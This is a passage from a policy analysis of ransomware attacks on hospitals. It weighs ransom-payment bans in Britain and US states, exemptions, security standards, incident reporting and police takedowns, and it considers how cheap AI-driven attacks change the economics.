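Sharing agreements alone achieve little because neighbouring hospitals have hardly anything to share. When those hospitals have spare capacity, the agreements cut the time to clear the backlog by about a third. The model does not estimate deaths, and its exact scores depend on assumed costs and partly invented computer networks. It also assumes that both sides have perfect information and that the attacker wants to cause as much disruption as possible, whereas a ransomware gang wants to be paid.

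If hospitals in a region can't divert patients to each other, it may be better to bring in staff from outside than to send patients on long journeys. Hospitals that still have a working scanner or blood bank could take the patients who need it most, but only if someone knows what is working where. *When the lights went out* reports that during the April 2025 power cut across Spain and Portugal, Portuguese hospitals made some decisions in isolation, and the head of the national health service had to move to another building to get a secure connection. A regional plan therefore needs a way to communicate that doesn't depend on any hospital's network, such as radios or a printed list of mobile numbers.

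## Rules on ransom payments and hospital security

Paying a ransom can help a hospital's patients, but it also makes other hospitals more attractive to attack. Hospitals can't easily resolve this conflict by themselves, so some governments have banned certain victims from paying. Bans don't keep intruders out, so governments also set security standards, collect reports of attacks and seize criminals' servers.

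### Why a promise not to pay is hard to keep

Attackers first decide whether hospitals are worth attacking, and each hospital they hit then decides whether to pay. In the earlier recovery example, a hospital without backups could pay $1 million for a key worth $2.7 million, a gain of $1.7 million. If every hospital refused to pay, attackers would earn nothing from encryption and have no reason to continue. But a hospital that promises to refuse has a strong motive to break the promise once its computers are down.

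A hospital also achieves very little by refusing to pay on its own. If attackers are equally likely to hit any of 1,000 hospitals, one hospital that switches from paying to refusing lowers the payment rate by only 0.1 percentage points. That hospital bears all the losses from refusing, while the other 999 get nearly all the benefit.

Debabrata Dey and Atanu Lahiri call this "extortionality", a combination of extortion and externality, according to the University of Kansas' *Corporate victims of ransomware may make matters worse by paying attackers*. In their game-theoretic model, presented in *Should We Outlaw Ransomware Payments?*, banning ransom payments corrects the problem in some cases and leaves society worse off in others.

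The penalty matters a lot. A hospital that considers only money will refuse to pay if

d × F > W − R

where d is the chance that the authorities discover the payment, F is the fine, W is the most the hospital would otherwise pay and R is the ransom. In the example, the expected fine has to exceed $1.7 million. A $2 million fine with a 50% chance of discovery is worth only $1 million, so the attackers could still collect up to $1.7 million. A weak ban therefore works more like a tax on ransoms, and attackers can respond by lowering their price.

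A ban on ransom payments stops hospitals from paying if the penalty is large enough, but it stops attacks only if attackers believe hospitals will obey it and can tell which hospitals it covers. Otherwise they attack as before, and the hospital can no longer pay to end the attack.

### The British plan

On 3 December 2026, the UK government announced that it would ban hospitals, schools, councils and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) says the ban will go into the National Security Bill, so it was not yet law in early December. According to BBC reporting cited in Zorz's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026), the ban will also cover data extortion without encryption, and organisations that break it could face fines.

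The plan follows a public consultation in early 2025. According to the Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025), 72% of respondents supported the ban and 23% opposed it. Among those from the public sector and critical infrastructure, 79% expected it to deter attackers, compared with 54% of the others. Only 233 people and organisations chose to complete the survey. The results are a reason to think that many affected organisations would accept a ban, but they are weak evidence that it would work.

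The official cost estimate is also of limited use. The Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* (2025) puts the cost of a targeted ban at £2.1 million over ten years, nearly all of it for running the scheme, and gives no figure for the benefits. It mentions that some victims may face higher recovery costs without a decryption key but doesn't estimate them. In the earlier example, recovering without a key cost one hospital an extra $3 million, about as much as the whole official estimate.

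The ban may change less for the NHS than for other organisations, because government policy already rules out using central government funds for ransoms. That policy has not stopped the attacks. In March 2024, a gang published three terabytes of patient data stolen from NHS Dumfries and Galloway, in Scotland, and the Synnovis attack came three months later. Some attackers may not have known about the policy or believed it, and the policy may have prevented other attacks, which nobody can count.

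It is unclear whether the ban would cover suppliers like the pathology company Synnovis, because the December announcement doesn't mention them. If suppliers are still allowed to pay, a gang could extort money by disabling the laboratory that hospitals use instead of the hospitals themselves. In the consultation, 62% of respondents wanted the ban to include suppliers to the public sector and critical infrastructure, and 27% did not.

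The main doubt is whether the ban would deter attacks. The Home Office sees little risk that attackers will turn to private companies instead, because most of them attack whoever they can get into. Some participants in a 2025 workshop at RUSI, a London defence think tank, objected that such attackers won't avoid hospitals either, according to Zorz. They also thought that British organisations probably make up less than 10% of ransomware victims worldwide. If the share is 5% and the ban covers a fifth of those victims, it applies to 1% of the worldwide total. Even perfect compliance would then lower a worldwide payment rate of 25% only to 24.75%.

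Attackers may also struggle to tell which organisations the ban covers. The government will not publish a full list of critical infrastructure, for security reasons. A spokesperson did not answer when asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't identify the victims barred from paying (Martin (2026), *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*). This is less of a problem for NHS hospitals, which are easy to recognise.

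### Bans in US states

North Carolina was the first US state to ban public bodies from paying ransoms, according to Hunton's *North Carolina Becomes First State to Prohibit Public Entities from Paying Ransoms*. The ban covers the entire public sector, including schools and the state university, StateScoop reports. Florida's law took effect on 1 July 2022. It bars state agencies, counties and municipalities from paying ransoms and requires them to report ransomware attacks within 12 hours of discovering them, according to Hunton's *Florida Enacts Law Prohibiting State Agencies from Paying Cyber Ransoms*.

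North Carolina's law also forbids any communication with the attackers, while Florida's appears to allow it, according to Mondaq's *Florida Follows North Carolina in Prohibiting State Agencies from Paying Ransoms*. Florida's approach seems better for a hospital, because talking can delay the publication of patients' records and reveal what the attackers took.

Tennessee restricts public-sector payments too, but US law generally leaves private organisations free to pay, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Dear Mary* (2024). Public-sector restrictions like Tennessee's therefore don't apply to most American hospitals, which are private non-profits or companies.

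No published study appears to have measured whether the state bans reduced attacks. Hospital data alone could hardly answer the question, because at the 2016–2021 rate a state with 100 hospitals would have only three or four attacks in six years. Even if a ban halved that number, the drop would be very hard to distinguish from chance.

A ban might still help after an attack. In The Record's *An inside look into states efforts to ban govt ransomware payments*, a North Carolina official said that the law removes the decision about whether to pay and lets the state's response team concentrate on recovery. That team includes the National Guard and emergency managers. A small public hospital barred from paying needs the team's help much more than a large one with its own specialists.

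### Exemptions when lives are at risk

In the British consultation, 43% of respondents favoured exemptions and 40% opposed them. Supporters were mainly worried about critical services, national security and threats to life. One suggested allowing payment only with high-level approval and when nothing else could prevent a catastrophe. Pennsylvania's Senate approved a similar bill that would let the governor authorise a payment from public funds.

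An argument against exempting some victims from a ban on ransom payments is that attackers would target them. Jason Kikta, an adviser to the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, says in Government Technology's *Banning Ransomware Payments Brings New Challenges* that waivers would point attackers to the "soft underbelly". Hospitals would be the most obvious candidates for a waiver. An exemption for threats to life could also reward attackers for endangering patients, because the government would be more likely to approve payment when an outage was more dangerous.

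Paying probably helps less than it first appears. Negotiation takes time, and Ireland's health service needed months to recover even with a working decryption key. Some patients already in hospital when an attack begins would die before any key could help.

Suppose payment prevents a third of the 2.4 extra deaths in the earlier example, saving 0.8 lives. If each further hospital attack causes another 2.4 deaths, an exemption causes more deaths than it prevents when more than one such attack results from every three ransoms paid.

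Cheaper attacks make it more likely that paying a ransom will lead to further attacks on hospitals. If attackers only break even and keep 80% of the money, a $1 million ransom supports $800,000 of attempts. If one attempt in ten succeeds, that is about four successful attacks at $20,500 per attempt, or 80 at $1,000 per attempt. If one victim in 20 is a hospital, the ransom leads to 0.2 further hospital attacks at the higher cost and four at the lower. The figure of four is surely too high, because suitable victims would run out, and the one in 20 is invented. But the direction of the effect seems right, so AI agents strengthen the case against exempting hospitals from a ban on ransom payments.

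If a ban had no exemptions, a desperate hospital might pay secretly, which would give the attackers something else to blackmail it with. Gregory reports in *Should there be a total ban on ransomware payments?* that the Ransomware Task Force, a group convened by the same think tank, thought an immediate US ban would increase the harm because most organisations were unprepared. That is a good reason to help hospitals protect their backups before a ban takes effect, but a weaker reason never to ban payments.

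### Whether automated attackers would respond

A ban on ransom payments can work even if an AI agent doesn't know the law, provided that the person who runs it notices the lost income. But cheap attacks can stay profitable at a much lower payment rate. Suppose one attempt in ten succeeds, the average ransom is $150,000, the affiliate keeps 80%, and each compromised victim requires $5,000 of human work. The table shows the payment rate at which the affiliate breaks even.

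| Cost of each attempt | Break-even payment rate |
|---|---|
| $2,000 | 21% |
| $500 | 8% |
| $500, with negotiation automated at almost no cost | 4% |

A ban that cut the payment rate from 25% to 10% would put the first affiliate out of business but not the other two. Exempting one hospital in ten could keep the cheaper attacks profitable if attackers could count on those hospitals to pay.

An attacker might not notice a narrow ban on ransom payments. *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021) models attackers as playing a lottery rather than choosing their victims. Someone who runs an AI agent against thousands of networks cares about the total income from ransoms, and a ban that affects 1% of those networks hardly changes it.

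However, agents could make a ban more effective after the break-in, because they can cheaply work out who the victim is. If a barred hospital has a 2% chance of paying, the affiliate's expected share is $2,400, which is less than the $5,000 cost of the human work, so the operator would do better to have the agent leave the hospital alone. If the agent also negotiates, there is no such saving, since encrypting one more network costs almost nothing. Criminals can also sell stolen patient data even if ransom payments are banned. A ban is therefore most likely to protect hospitals from attackers who still spend their own time on each victim.

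### Minimum security standards

In the United States, the main security standard for hospitals is the HIPAA Security Rule, which covers electronic patient data. Some of its safeguards are required and others are "addressable", meaning that an organisation can use an alternative if it documents a good reason. In January 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing most of this flexibility. Under the proposal, hospitals would have to use multi-factor authentication, encrypt patient data, divide their networks into separate segments, scan for vulnerabilities at least every six months, and have written procedures for restoring critical systems within 72 hours.

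HHS estimated that the changes would cost the organisations covered a total of about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four. Hospital associations objected to the expense and the short compliance deadline. They also argued that many of the largest thefts of patient records happened at suppliers, not hospitals. This is partly right, as the attack on Change Healthcare showed, but the proposal also covered suppliers that handle patient data. HHS had not finalised the proposal by the end of 2025.

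New York set its own security rules for general hospitals without waiting for the federal government. The first requirement, to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, took effect in October 2024. Hospitals had another year to meet the others, which include having a chief information security officer, assessing risks regularly and using multi-factor authentication for access from outside. The state had also set aside $500 million for health care technology, including security.

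The EU's NIS2 directive covers medium-sized and large health care providers. It makes managers responsible for security and allows fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for the most important organisations. Member states had to put it into national law by October 2024, but most missed the deadline. In January 2025, the European Commission added an action plan for hospitals, which proposed a support centre, an early warning service and vouchers to help smaller hospitals pay for security.

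Small rural hospitals are the hardest case for any of these rules. About 0.7% of critical access hospitals suffered a ransomware attack in the six years to 2021, or roughly 0.12% a year. If an attack would cost a hospital $2 million, a standard that halved the risk would save it an expected $1,200 a year. Even if the harm to everyone else were ten times as large, the total benefit would be about $13,000 a year, too little to pay for one security specialist.

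AI agents could change this calculation by raising the risk at rural hospitals. If it reached the 4.8% that other hospitals faced, the total benefit would be about $88,000 a year, which could justify paying an outside company to monitor several hospitals together. The hospital's own share would still be only $8,000. Because most of the benefit goes to other people, there is a good case for public funding. Fines would mainly take money from the hospitals that have the least to spend.

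### Reporting attacks

Governments know little about how many attacks there are. In its options assessment, the Home Office estimated that a mandatory reporting system would receive between 858 and 13,002 reports a year from private organisations in Britain. It based these figures on the number of incidents reported to the data protection regulator, with adjustments. That number rose from 173 in one quarter of 2023 to 511 in the next. A single attack on a supplier can lead many of its customers to file separate reports, so a rise like this doesn't necessarily mean there were more attacks.

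Under the British plan, medium-sized and large organisations would have to report a ransomware attack within 72 hours of discovering it and send a second report after 28 days. Martin notes that this is weaker than earlier proposals, which would have required every victim to report. Victims outside the ban would also have had to declare a payment before making it, so that the government could block payments to sanctioned criminals. Victims would now disclose payments only afterwards.

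NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month. The early warning is useful if the authorities warn other hospitals quickly. When agents can take over a victim's systems in about three hours, a warning sent within 24 hours could still come too late for hospitals attacked on the same night.

The later reports could fill some of the gaps in the evidence by recording how long services were down, how many ambulances the hospital diverted, whether its backups survived and whether investigators found signs of an AI agent. Researchers also need reports from hospitals that stopped an intruder early. Penalties for paying ransoms could discourage reporting, because a hospital that paid illegally would have a reason to hide the attack. Several respondents to the British consultation raised this concern.

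### Police action against ransomware groups

Police rarely arrest the people who attack hospitals, many of whom live in Russia and other countries that don't cooperate. But police can still seize servers, publish gangs' secrets and freeze money. After an international operation against LockBit in February 2024, many of its affiliates had spent money but earned nothing, according to the Home Office. The operation also revealed that LockBit had broken its promises to delete data, which gave later victims a reason not to pay.

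The effects of police operations against ransomware gangs don't always last. The ALPHV gang reportedly responded to one by urging its affiliates to attack hospitals, and it hit Change Healthcare two months later. An operation that weakens a gang without stopping it may remove the gang's reasons for restraint.

Police now also target the services that many gangs share. In May 2025, in Operation Endgame, they seized servers and disrupted several kinds of malware that gangs used to get into networks. *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* includes Darkweb IQ's monthly counts of criminals' private offers to sell network access. The count was 725 in May, rose to 1,127 in June and did not fall below the May level until September. These figures show no immediate shortage of access, although sellers may have been using passwords they had stolen earlier,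 and there might have been more offers without the operation.

Chainalysis concludes that such operations have raised criminals' costs without drastically reducing the number of attacks. There is some evidence of a longer-lasting effect on their income, as victims paid at least $1 billion in 2023, about $892 million in 2024 and a similar amount in 2025. Better backups and growing distrust of attackers probably explain part of the fall.

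Sanctions could reinforce a payment ban, but only if governments enforce them. Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024, and paying them is already illegal. Martin reports that British authorities did not open their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions until 2026. This suggests that d, the chance of discovery in the formula for a hospital's decision, is very small.

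AI agents may make police action against ransomware groups harder. A takedown is most effective when many affiliates depend on one operator's website, software and reputation. "Lone wolf" attackers were the largest category in Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, at 17%. An attacker who works alone with an agent and leaked ransomware has no operator for the police to shut down, but still needs stolen passwords, servers and a way to launder the money. Police can disrupt those services without knowing who the attacker is.
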